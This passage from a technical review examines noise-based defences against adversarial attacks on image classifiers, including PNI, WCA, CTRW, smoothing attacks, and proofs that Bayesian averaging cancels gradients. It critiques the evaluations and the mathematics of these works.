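More noise makes the gradient harder for an attacker to estimate, but it also makes the classifier less accurate, so a designer has to decide how much to add and where. Adv-BNN learns the size of the noise in each weight during training, and other defences also learn their noise. Noise raises the average loss on clean images, so ordinary training shrinks it towards zero. Each defence therefore needs something to keep the noise large, such as adversarial training, a reward for noise or a fixed minimum.

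### One noise level per layer

*Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) introduced PNI, which relies on adversarial training. PNI adds Gaussian noise to every weight in a layer, with a standard deviation $\alpha$ times that of the layer's weights, and trains one $\alpha$ per layer. When a ResNet-20 was trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, every $\alpha$ fell below 0.01 and PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. When half of the training loss came from PGD images, $\alpha$ was between 0.049 and 0.771 in the first five layers, and most of the other layers had almost no noise.

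Against seven-step PGD with $\epsilon = 8/255$, this network scored 45.94%, compared with 39.14% for ordinary adversarial training. With the noise switched off at prediction, it scored 31.45%. If the curvature correction is small, an attacker who averages over the noise with EOT faces something close to the noise-free network, so the lower score suggests that EOT would remove the whole gain. The prediction is less clear for deeper networks, because a ResNet-56 scored 41.6% with its noise off, slightly more than the 40.1% for ordinary adversarial training.

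Rakin and colleagues concluded that their gain did not come from misleading gradients. PNI showed none of the five symptoms of obfuscation that they took from Athalye and colleagues, and its accuracy stopped falling after 40 PGD steps. Such a plateau is weak evidence that the gradients were not misleading, as the tests of Adv-BNN showed, and Rakin and colleagues did not test PNI against EOT.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, ran the missing test by training ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacking them with PGD, using ten steps and five restarts.

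| Network | Clean | PGD, one draw | PGD, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | 82.90% | 65.44% | – |
| PNI, one level per layer | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| Adversarial training, $\epsilon = 4/255$ | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| PNI, one level per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| PNI, one level per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

At 4/255, PNI's gain of 9.7 points became a loss of 6.4 when the attack averaged over noise draws. Some of that loss may be a trade-off for better clean accuracy, which rose by 3.9 points. At 2/255, where clean accuracy is nearly equal, PNI is still 2.7 points behind. The same reversal appeared in a vision transformer when EOT used only five draws per step. At 4/255, PNI raised the transformer's accuracy under ordinary PGD from 27.24% to 31.07%, but EOT lowered it to 25.90%.

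PNI therefore passes the five-symptom checklist even though most of its apparent robustness comes from noisy gradients. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case, but researchers who proposed later defences used it as proof that their gradients were sound.

### Noise aligned with the classifier

*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* rewards the network for keeping its noise. The defence, WCA, puts Gaussian noise $z$ with covariance $\Sigma$ just before the last layer, which computes the class scores from a vector of features $f(x)$. With two classes, the score is

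$$h(x) = w^\top\big(f(x)+z\big) + b, \qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma),$$

and its sign decides the class. The noise adds a Gaussian term to the score with standard deviation $s = \sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. If the noise-free network has margin $m$, a single draw is wrong with probability $\Phi(-m/s)$. An attack that lowers the margin by at most $\Delta$ raises this probability by at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\,w^\top\Sigma w}},$$

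because the standard normal density never exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. This is the paper's main theorem. The training loss accordingly subtracts $\sum_c \ln(w_c^\top\Sigma w_c)$, summed over the classes, which favours noise along the directions that the last layer uses to tell classes apart. An $L_2$ penalty on $w$ and $\Sigma$ stops training from simply inflating them.

The theorem limits how much an attack can reduce accuracy, but that reduction can be small even for a bad classifier. Suppose the margin is $m=1$ and the attack can lower it by 1.5. With $s=0.5$, the attack raises the error rate from 2% to 84%. With $s=5$, it raises the error rate only from 42% to 54%, mainly because the classifier was already close to guessing.

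That last observation holds generally for noise in this position, because the scores are linear in $z$ and their averages therefore equal the noise-free scores. If the noise-free network scores a rival class above the true class on an altered image, the true class beats that rival in fewer than half of all draws, whatever $\Sigma$ is. Let $r$ be the share of images on which no allowed change fools the noise-free network. Single-draw accuracy under the best attack is at most $(1+r)/2$. An evaluator can therefore find an upper limit on the defence's robustness by turning the noise off and running an ordinary attack.

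Without adversarial training, a ResNet-18 with WCA classified 93.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 71.4% under ten-step PGD with 50 draws per step. With independent noise for each feature, accuracy under attack was 55.9%. If 71.4% were the true robust accuracy, the network without noise would have to classify at least 42.8% of images correctly under every attack. When the researchers instead trained an ordinary network and learned the noise afterwards, accuracy under attack was 41.6%. A similar ordinary network without noise had 3.9% accuracy under ordinary PGD, so by the same reasoning, robust accuracy with the learned noise could be at most about 52%.

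Random gradients cannot explain much of WCA's result. With two classes, every draw gives a loss gradient that is a positive multiple of the same vector, so the signed step is identical for all draws. With ten classes, the noise only changes how the gradient weights a fixed set of class directions. Accordingly, going from one draw to 50 lowered accuracy by just 3.7 points, from 75.1%. Other results in the same paper suggest that the attack failed for a different reason:

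| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCA, PGD with 100 restarts | 73.2% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 28.2% |
| WCA, Square attack | 51.7% | 50.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 36.9% |
| No defence, PGD with 100 restarts | 45.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PGD removes 20 points at 1/255, but making the allowed change 16 times larger removes only another 3.5. Square, a black-box attack that tries random square patches without using gradients, does 22 points more damage than PGD at 8/255. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* calls such an ordering a typical sign of masked gradients. The WCA paper reported that its defence passed this check, but the comparison used an attack that changes a few pixels, not Square. Square queries a random classifier many times, so some of its successes may be lucky draws. Like PGD's, its results depend little on $\epsilon$.

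Saturated probabilities are a plausible cause. The training term rewards large noise, and the network can stay accurate despite the noise by making its features larger. The penalty applies to the last layer and the covariance but not to the layers that produce the features. Large features would push the true class's probability close to 1 and leave almost no gradient, as happened with Däubener and Fischer's infinite mixture. An attack on the class scores might therefore do better.

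### An attack that also averages over nearby inputs

A year after presenting WCA at a 2021 conference, the same four researchers published an attack on it. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, argued that many stochastic networks look robust because their loss is rugged, with small bumps that send a gradient attack in the wrong direction. They smoothed the loss by averaging it over Gaussian noise added to the input, an operation called the Weierstrass transform. Against a random network, their attack averages over both kinds of noise before each PGD step:

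$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(x+\eta_i,y;w_j), \qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $m$ is the number of nearby inputs and $n$ is the number of draws of the network. With $m=1$ and no input noise this is EOT, and with $n=1$ it is smoothing alone. They set both $m$ and $n$ to 16 and $\sigma$ to 0.05. A much larger $\sigma$ would sample images too different from the original, and a much smaller one would leave the bumps in place.

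They retrained each defence and attacked it on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Besides PNI and WCA, they tested three other defences. Learn2Perturb extends PNI with a separate noise level for each parameter. SE-SNN adds noise only before the last layer and rewards high entropy in that noise. Anti-Adversaries is deterministic and shifts each input towards the network's current prediction before classifying it.

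| Defence (ResNet-18) | PGD, 10 steps | With smoothing | PGD, 100 steps | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |

Taking more steps lowered Learn2Perturb's accuracy by 35.6 points, and smoothing then lowered it by only 2.3 more. WCA lost 3.1 points to the extra steps and 21 to smoothing. On CIFAR-100, the 100-step smoothed attack lowered WCA's accuracy from 39.0% to 10.8%. Smoothing also strengthened an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone, though by less on CIFAR-10. The evaluation did not include an adversarially trained network without noise, so it does not show whether PNI's 13.7% is worse than the same training would have achieved without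 randomness.

Eustratiadis and colleagues concluded that smoothing and EOT solve different problems, because EOT improves the gradient at one point and gives no information about the surrounding points. They tested each separately with ten-step PGD:

| Defence | Neither | Smoothing, 16 points | EOT, 16 draws | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 50.6% | 48.7% | 49.1% | 34.8% |
| Learn2Perturb | 58.9% | 55.0% | 54.4% | 47.2% |
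| SE-SNN | 46.6% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 21.3% |
| WCA | 72.0% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 53.3% |

This comparison does not separate the effect of smoothing from that of better averaging over the weights, because the combined attack takes 256 gradients per step and each attack on its own takes 16. With 32 samples, each was still weaker than the combination, but 32 is far fewer than 256. A run with 256 draws at a single point would show how much each effect contributes to PNI's 14-point fall.

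Sampling error alone also makes a plot of the loss look rough if each point uses fresh draws, even when the true average is smooth. Reusing the same draws at every point would remove that error. The evidence for real bumps is strongest for Anti-Adversaries, which has no randomness to average out and still lost 19.3 points to smoothing in the ten-step attack.

### Random weights with a minimum and a maximum

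In a 2023 conference paper, *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, Ma, Dong and Xu limited the noise directly. Their defence, Constrained Trainable Random Weights (CTRW), multiplies each value entering an early layer by a random factor $W_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is standard Gaussian noise. Adversarial training sets $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. Without limits, training drove most of the $\sigma_i$ to nearly zero, so they required the sum of the $\sigma_i$ to stay above a lower bound. They intended this bound to make the gradients of two noise draws differ, and an upper bound to keep the outputs similar.

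The lower bound comes from a lemma about the cosine between two draws of the factors, $W$ and $W'$. The lemma states that if the sum of the $\sigma_i$ is large enough, the cosine falls below a small threshold with probability greater than $F(\alpha)$, where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function. The proof requires $\alpha$ to be negative, so the guaranteed probability is less than one half. In the experiments $\alpha$ had magnitude 0.001, which gives a guaranteed probability of 49.96%.

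The measured share was lower than that. With the constraint on, 4,558 of the sampled pairs met the condition for CIFAR-10, a share of 45.6%, and for CIFAR-100 the share was 41.2%. An error in the proof explains how the guarantee can fail. For a fixed $W$ and a fixed threshold $t$ on the dot product, the correct probability is

$$P(W\cdot W'\le t) = F\left(\frac{t-\sum_i W_i\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i W_i^2\sigma_i^2}}\right).$$

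The proof in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness through Random Sampling under Constraints* (2023) instead divides by $\sum_i\sigma_i\sum_i|W_i|$, and it also omits $W_i$ from the numerator's sum. With $m$ equal entries, that denominator is too large by a factor of $m^{3/2}$, or about 170,000 if there is one entry for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image. This pushes the result towards $F(0)$, which is one half, and so overstates how often two draws differ.

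The upper bound has a different weakness. Its lemma guarantees that the output under one noise draw minus the output under another is less than a small positive amount, with probability at least $F(\beta/\sqrt2)$. With the published $\beta = 0.01$, that minimum is 50.3%. The two draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to give the larger output, and the probability is already at least 50% for noise of any size.

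The bounds did identify a useful range for tuning. When the sum of the $\sigma_i$ rose from 1 to 1,024, accuracy under PGD rose from 54.59% to 67.72%, and clean accuracy also improved slightly. The best sum, 2,048, lay between the lower bound of 1,000 and the estimated upper bound of 2,400. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with $\epsilon = 8/255$:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
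|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 81.84% | 56.70% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| CTRW without the bounds | 83.64% | 58.93% | 54.59% | 54.99% |
| CTRW with noise fixed at the lower bound | 82.62% | 65.18% | 67.75% | 72.03% |
| CTRW | 83.69% | 66.49% | 69.48% | 73.56% |

For ordinary adversarial training, accuracy falls from left to right, as expected when attacks get stronger. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so it should do at least as much damage as plain PGD. Against CTRW the order reverses, with one-step FGSM doing the most damage and AutoAttack the least. The reversal appears only when the noise is large, which suggests that the randomness causes it, not the network's design. On ImageNet, too, accuracy rose from 59.29% to 60.16% when the attacker took 50 PGD steps instead of 10.

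Extra steps do not help because the printed test procedure samples one set of factors, runs every PGD step on that fixed network, and then samples another set to classify the result. The attack gradually fits the altered image to a network that the defender will not use. This is weaker than the usual one-draw attack, which at least changes the draw at every step. The 69.48% therefore measures how poorly adversarial images transfer between two particular draws.

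*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) identified a further problem with using AutoAttack on random classifiers when testing image-cleaning defences. AutoAttack returns either the original image or the result of one of its attacks. If it chooses based on a single random prediction, it can discard an image that would fool the classifier on most draws. Choosing the candidate with the lowest accuracy over 20 predictions reduced measured accuracy by up to 10 points, to about the level found by PGD with ten draws per step. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plain PGD without EOT also beat AutoAttack.

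CTRW's supplement contains a test labelled EOT, but it uses a retrained network and takes only one new draw at each PGD step, without averaging over draws. Ma and colleagues reported that accuracy was 6.8% above the baseline and 13.4% below the original result. If these are percentage points under 20-step PGD, they imply accuracies of 59.0% and 56.1% respectively. The original gain of 17.3 points would then shrink to between 4 and 7, even before any averaging. They suggested that resampling during the attack makes its gradients more like those at prediction, which is also why an attacker would resample.

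Another result in the supplement casts doubt on the role of the random factors. Without adversarial training, CTRW had 3.44% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. The attack succeeded almost every time even though it was built on a different draw from the one used to classify the image. If the bounds were active in that run, large noise did not stop adversarial images from transferring between draws. No independent re-evaluation of CTRW appears to have been published, so its accuracy against an attacker who averages many draws is unknown.

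### When a network gets used to its noise

A network has to work despite its noise, so it learns during training to give the same answer for every draw of the noise. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that this removes the protection. They studied defences that randomly transform an image before an ordinary network classifies it. If the network gave every transformed image the same label as the original, attacking the defended network would be the same as attacking the undefended one.

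Their theoretical example has one input and two equally common classes, $y=\pm1$, with $x$ drawn from a Gaussian around $y$ with variance 1. The best classifier uses the sign of $x$. The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. At first the classifier stays the same, then training shifts its threshold to compensate for the noise's mean, and finally the defender takes a majority vote over many draws. With $\sigma = 1$ and an attacker who can move $x$ by 0.5, their formulas give these values:

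| Classifier | Correct before the attack | Share of those that survive | Correct after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, original threshold | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, shifted threshold | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues defined robustness as in the middle column, which counts only inputs that were classified correctly before the attack. By that measure, the noise helps, but the benefit shrinks as the classifier adapts, and the vote removes it completely. In the last column, which counts all inputs, the noise never helps. The noise makes the classifier misclassify some vulnerable inputs before the attack begins, so they no longer count as successes for the attacker in the middle column.

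They found the same pattern in real networks. They applied up to six random transformations to photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. Gaussian noise on the input also protected much less after fine-tuning, especially against attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class.

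They also repeated published attacks on five random defences, using one draw per step instead of 10 to 1,000. With suitable step sizes and enough steps, these attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against stochastic activation pruning, one of the five defences, 500 single-draw steps succeeded on every image. Averaging gradients over several draws (EOT) helped when the noise was large. Against Gaussian input noise of standard deviation 0.5, 100 steps with ten draws each produced the chosen wrong class on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

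Part of the argument also applies to weight noise. The one-input classifier computes the sign of $x+\theta$, so the random $\theta$ could be noise on the classifier's bias, one of its weights. And if all draws of a network's weights agree on the label of every input, clean or altered, the randomness gives no protection. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a network of the PNI type similarly had to adapt to its noise. Slightly increasing the noise only at prediction reduced its accuracy to chance, and training with the noise restored its clean accuracy.

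The theorem does not extend to deep networks with noisy weights. In the example, voting recovers the original classifier exactly, but averaging over the weights of a deep network can produce a function with different decision boundaries. The network's predictions could also agree across weight draws on clean images but disagree on altered ones, since training on clean images only enforces agreement on clean images. Gao and colleagues suggested that future defences aim for this kind of disagreement.

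Training can also shrink weight noise, which it cannot do to fixed preprocessing. This happened in both PNI and CTRW without adversarial training or a minimum noise level. WCA appears to contradict the trade-off, because accuracy under PGD was 71.4% when the noise and the network were learned together and 41.6% when the noise was learned afterwards, with almost the same clean accuracy. But the Square attack reduced the jointly trained network's accuracy to 49.0%, so much of that difference may come from the failure of PGD.

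### Noise shaped by the attacks themselves

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (June 2026), Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues took the direction of the noise from measurements. Neurons in the cortex respond differently to repeated presentations of the same stimulus, and the researchers asked whether correlated variation of that kind could make artificial networks more robust. They added the noise to the activations, the values passed between layers, while the weights stayed fixed.

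They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, attacked its training images, and recorded how each attack changed the activations of the second layer. The covariance of those changes became the covariance of Gaussian noise added at the same layer. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean images with the noise on. They compared this noise with two alternatives that had the same total variance but no correlations between units. The first was called "diagonal", and the second, "equal", also had the same variance in every unit.

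| Attack, $\epsilon = 0.16$ | Full covariance | Diagonal | Equal | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Auto-PGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

These are averages over ten trained networks. The study's text also gives 55% for full covariance under Auto-PGD at $\epsilon = 0.166$, which conflicts with the 33% here. Elsewhere it reports 55% at $\epsilon = 0.10$, so the 0.166 is probably a mistake.

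Preble and colleagues generated these attacks with a standard software library and do not mention averaging over draws (EOT). The order of the attacks looks normal, with Auto-PGD doing the most damage and Square the least, but PNI also showed no warning signs and lost its advantage once the attacker averaged over draws. The advantage of full covariance over equal noise could therefore reflect either a more robust network or noise that disturbs the attacker's gradient more effectively.

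The method gives some reason to expect a real effect, because adding noise that moves activations in the same directions as an attack resembles training the later layers on attacked images. This could help even with the noise off at prediction. The exact attack used to shape the noise matters little. At $\epsilon = 0.18$, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 33% with a covariance measured from images with plain Gaussian noise and 25% with one measured from Auto-PGD itself.

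WCA and the study by Preble and colleagues differ on where noise should go. WCA's training term increases the noise along the directions that separate the classes, because this limits how much an attack can change the probability of an error. Preble and colleagues hypothesised that noise should be smallest in those directions and largest in directions that do not affect the class. They acknowledged that their measured covariance did not achieve this ideal, because it reduced accuracy on clean images. Attacking both kinds of network with the noise off, and then with many draws per step, would show which choice improves the underlying classifier.

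Standard adversarial training outperformed the structured noise. Against PGD with $\epsilon = 0.1$, it reached 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for noise with full covariance. If the attack is otherwise sound, averaging over noise draws could only lower the 57% figure.

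## The proof that Bayesian averaging cancels the gradient

With defences such as PNI and WCA, the designer has to choose how much noise to add and keep training from shrinking it. Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that a full BNN needs no such tuning. In their account, the exact posterior varies in the directions that attackers exploit, so the gradients of different draws cancel. The expected gradient would then be zero, and an attacker who averages gradients over draws would have no direction to follow.

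### The theorem and its four steps

Real inputs lie on the data manifold, a small part of the space of possible inputs. An MNIST digit, for example, is a point with 784 coordinates, but almost every such point looks like static. If the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space, an attacker can move an input in tangent directions, which run along the manifold, or in normal directions, which leave it at right angles. Brightening a corner pixel that is black in every digit moves the image in a normal direction.

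The theorem applies to a network wide enough to represent the true function, fully trained on unlimited data, with weights drawn from the exact posterior. If the manifold is smooth almost everywhere, then at almost every point $x$ on it

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big] = 0.$$

FGSM takes a step along the sign of this vector, so it would leave the input unchanged. The proof has four steps.

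1. **Zero loss.** Earlier theorems show that gradient descent on a very wide network, given unlimited data, reaches zero loss everywhere on the manifold. All draws therefore agree on the manifold, though they can differ away from it.
2. **A normal gradient.** The loss is zero all along the manifold, so its gradient has no tangent component. If the manifold filled the input space around $x$, there would be no normal directions and the gradient would be zero for every network. Gradient attacks can therefore succeed only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space.
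3. **An opposite network.** Take weights $w$ whose loss has normal gradient $v$ at $x$. Add to the network's function a smooth function that is zero on the manifold but slopes across it. A wide enough network can represent the sum, so some weights $w'$ give the same outputs on the manifold and the normal gradient $-v$.
4. **Equal weight.** Both networks fit the data equally well, so they have the same likelihood. Under an uninformative prior, which Carbone and colleagues took to be uniform or a wide Gaussian, they also have the same posterior weight, and $v$ and $-v$ cancel.

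### Data on a line

Suppose the input has two coordinates, all the data lie on the line $x_1=x_2$, and the correct output is $x_1$. A linear network $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ fits perfectly whenever $w_1+w_2=1$, so the weights $(3,-2)$ and $(-2,3)$ both fit. If an attacker moves the input off the line by $(0.1,-0.1)$, the first network's output rises by 0.5 and the second's falls by 0.5. The average of the two networks is $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$, so its output does not change.

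The same argument applies to a network with hidden layers. Suppose we swap the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ in every first-layer unit. The two inputs are equal on the line, so the network's output there does not change. Off the line, the swap replaces the network's function with its mirror image, which reverses the normal gradient. If the prior is symmetric in the two weights, the swapped network is as probable as the original. The expected normal gradient of the output is therefore zero at any width and with any amount of data, provided the expectation exists.

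This cancellation depends on uncertainty that more data cannot remove. If one setting of the weights were uniquely best, the posterior would shrink towards it as data accumulated, and the BNN would end up as vulnerable as that single network.

### An opposite network is not enough

Step 3 proves only that an opposite network exists. If 90% of the posterior had normal gradient $v$ and 10% had $-v$, every network would have an opposite, but the average would be $0.8v$.

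Step 4 is meant to rule this out by giving $w$ and $w'$ equal posterior density, but equal density is not enough, because one gradient may come from a larger region of weight space than its opposite. Suppose a weight $a$ is uniformly distributed between $-3$ and $1$, and the normal slope is $a$ when $a$ is negative and $3a$ when it is positive. Every slope between $-3$ and $3$ has an opposite, and every weight has the same density. But the slope is negative over three quarters of the range of $a$, and its mean is $-0.75$. For the average to vanish, the pairing must preserve total probability, as the swap on the line does.

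Such a pairing may not exist on a curved manifold. Suppose the data lie on the parabola $x_2=x_1^2$, the correct output is $x_2$, and the model is $ax_1^2+bx_2$, with independent zero-mean Gaussian priors of variance $\tau^2$ on $a$ and $b$. Unlimited data determine only that $a+b=1$, so the posterior for $b$ is Gaussian with mean ½ and variance $\tau^2/2$. The normal at the origin points along $x_2$, so the expected normal gradient there is ½.

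Widening the prior by increasing $\tau$ makes $b=-½$ almost as probable as $b=½$, but the mean of $b$ stays at ½ for every $\tau$. This model is much simpler than a wide neural network, so it does not refute the theorem, but it shows that an opposite network and a wide Gaussian prior are not enough to guarantee the cancellation.

### Two later versions of the proof

In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) described the earlier result more cautiously. They said the 2020 paper had proved that an opposite network exists and had conjectured from this that the average vanishes. They also recognised that sets of weights with opposite gradients must have equal posterior probability.

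In their 2022 proof, Bortolussi and colleagues put a flat prior on functions instead of weights, so adding the same function to every member of a set leaves the set's prior probability unchanged. They also assume that the posterior converges to a distribution with zero loss on the manifold as the amount of data grows. Adding one function that is zero on the manifold can then turn all the networks with normal gradients near $v$ into networks with normal gradients near any other value $v'$. All normal gradients are therefore equally probable, and Bortolussi and colleagues concluded that the positive and negative ones cancel.

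A flat prior over the whole real line is not a true probability distribution, as Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledged. If every interval of length 1 has the same probability, the total is either infinite or zero, never 1. Statisticians often use such priors safely because the data turn them into a proper posterior, but here the data carry no information about the normal gradient, so its posterior is also flat and has no defined mean.

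Their February 2024 revision avoids this problem by using Gaussian priors. A BNN with Gaussian priors converges to a Gaussian process as its width grows without limit. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The revision proves that if the data lie on a linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin), the expected normal gradient of the output is zero on that subspace.

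| Version | Prior | Amount of data | Data manifold | Expected gradient that vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Uniform or wide Gaussian | Unlimited | Smooth almost everywhere | Whole gradient of the loss |
| 2022 | Flat over functions | Unlimited | Smooth and closed | Normal gradient of the output |
| 2024 | Gaussian | Any | Linear subspace | Normal gradient of the output |

The 2024 result follows from a short calculation. The mean of a Gaussian process after training has the form $\bar f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$, where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the kernel $k$ measures how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. For a fully connected network whose first-layer weights all have the same prior variance, $k(x,x_i)$ depends only on the lengths of $x$ and $x_i$ and their dot product. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is therefore a linear combination of $x$ and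 $x_i$. Both lie in the subspace, so the gradient of $\bar f$ has no component normal to it.

On a curved manifold, $x$ and $x_i$ generally have components along the normal at $x$, so the argument fails. Widening the prior does not fix this, because the prior's overall scale cancels out of $\bar f$ when the training outputs contain no noise.

The subspace must also pass through the origin. Suppose all the data lie on the line $x_2=1$, the correct output is always 2, and the model is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ with equal Gaussian priors. The data fix the sum $w_2+b=2$ but not $w_2$ or $b$ separately, so each has a posterior mean of 1, and the expected gradient normal to the line is 1 rather than 0. Subtracting the same average brightness from every pixel of an image could create such an offset, because a pixel that is always black would then have a constant nonzero value.

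### Gradients measured on a line

The 2024 revision includes an experiment with data on the line $x_1=x_2$ and the target function $0.2x_1^2-x_1$. Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, using HMC for the BNNs and stochastic gradient descent for ordinary networks. They measured the average size of the gradient component perpendicular to the line at 70 points on it. The noise level is the BNN's assumed standard deviation for errors in the training outputs.

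| Hidden units | BNN, noise 0.4 | BNN, noise 0.1 | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

The average gradient along the line was between 1.2 and 1.3 for these BNNs and about 1.5 for the ordinary networks. The gradient, which an attacker can still use, stayed large because the target itself changes along the line.

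Bortolussi and colleagues took the decline with width as a sign that the networks were approaching the infinite limit. The swap argument suggests a different explanation. If the prior treats both inputs alike, the exact posterior gives a normal gradient of zero even with 16 hidden units, so the remaining gradient would come from using too few draws or from HMC's imperfect exploration of the posterior.

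The ordinary networks have larger normal gradients partly because training never corrects those gradients. Each gradient descent update changes a first-layer unit's weights only along the training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the line keeps its random starting value. If the starting distribution is symmetric in the two inputs, training produces each network and its mirror image equally often, so the average over many such networks would also have a zero normal gradient. The Bayesian posterior is therefore not the only ensemble with this property on flat data, as Carbone and colleagues had suspected.

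### When every network already has a zero loss gradient

The 2020 theorem concerns the gradient of the loss, and for common losses averaging has nothing to cancel. Cross-entropy and squared error are never negative, so an input with zero loss is a minimum of the loss. A smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum, in normal as well as tangent directions. Writing the loss as $\ell(f)$, the chain rule gives

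$$\nabla_x L = \ell'(f)\,\nabla_x f,$$

and $\ell'(f)$ is zero where a smooth, non-negative loss is zero. The theorem's conclusion then holds for every single network, with or without a posterior.

This also undermines the claim by Bortolussi and colleagues, in the 2022 version, that a network with zero loss on the manifold generally still has a non-zero loss gradient normal to it. They used this claim to explain why accurate classifiers have adversarial examples, but the gradient is zero for cross-entropy and squared error.

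Averaging can matter when the attacker uses a different objective. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, uses logits, and the gradient of a logit, or of the margin between two logits, need not be zero on the manifold. Averaging can also matter for absolute error, which has a kink at its minimum, and for ambiguous data. If 90% of people give an image one label and 10% give it another, a perfect network assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss for either label is above zero. The gradient components normal to the manifold may then cancel across draws. But if the correct probability changes along the manifold, the tangent component is the same for every draw and averaging does not remove it.

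A real classifier cannot reach zero cross-entropy, because a probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite logit. Its loss gradient is non-zero but shrinks as its confidence grows. Carbone and colleagues offered evidence from half-moons, a toy dataset with two crescent-shaped classes. Expected loss gradients on this dataset shrank as networks and training sets grew. Falling loss could produce the same trend in a single network, so the result does not isolate the effect of averaging.

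The theorem averages the gradients of each draw's loss, whereas a strong attack on the predictive mean uses the gradient of the average prediction's loss. On the manifold, the two gradients coincide in the limit because all draws give the same output. The normal gradients of mirror-image pairs also cancel under both losses. The theorem does not cover inputs away from the manifold, where the draws can disagree and the two gradients can therefore differ.

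### What can happen a short distance away

A zero gradient at an input does not rule out adversarial examples nearby. Suppose a classifier has three classes, and an attacker changes an input by a distance $t$ in a normal direction. The posterior consists of two equally probable draws with logits $(4,\,20t,\,-20t)$ and $(4,\,-20t,\,20t)$, where the first logit belongs to the true class. The two draws are mirror images, so the expected gradient of every logit is zero. The mean probabilities nevertheless change quickly:

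| Distance $t$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 96.5% | 87.9% | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| Each wrong class | 1.8% | 6.1% | 25.0% | 44.0% |

At $t=0.3$ both draws misclassify the input with high confidence, although they predict different classes. FGSM fails here because the loss gradient is zero at $t=0$. PGD succeeds from a random starting point because the gradient already points away from the manifold at $t=0.01$, and signed steps carry the input to $t=0.3$. A random point in the allowed region almost never lies on a manifold of lower dimension, so a random start is enough to violate the theorem's conditions.

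Cancellation sometimes protects the classifier. With two classes, suppose the log-odds of the true class are $z+ct$ for one draw and $z-ct$ for its mirror image, with $z$ positive. The mean probability of the true class then stays above one half at every distance. If both log-odds also contain a term $-kt^2$, however, the prediction becomes wrong once $kt^2$ exceeds $z$. The gradient at $t=0$ is the same in both cases, so it does not show whether the classifier is robust.

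*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same kind of data. If the training inputs lie in a hyperplane, the posterior for the first-layer weights that respond to movement off the hyperplane is identical to the prior. Those weights can vary widely, so moving an input off the hyperplane can badly disrupt the averaged prediction. The MAP solution, which is the single most probable setting of the weights, sets them to zero because they do nothing to fit the data and a Gaussian prior favours small values.

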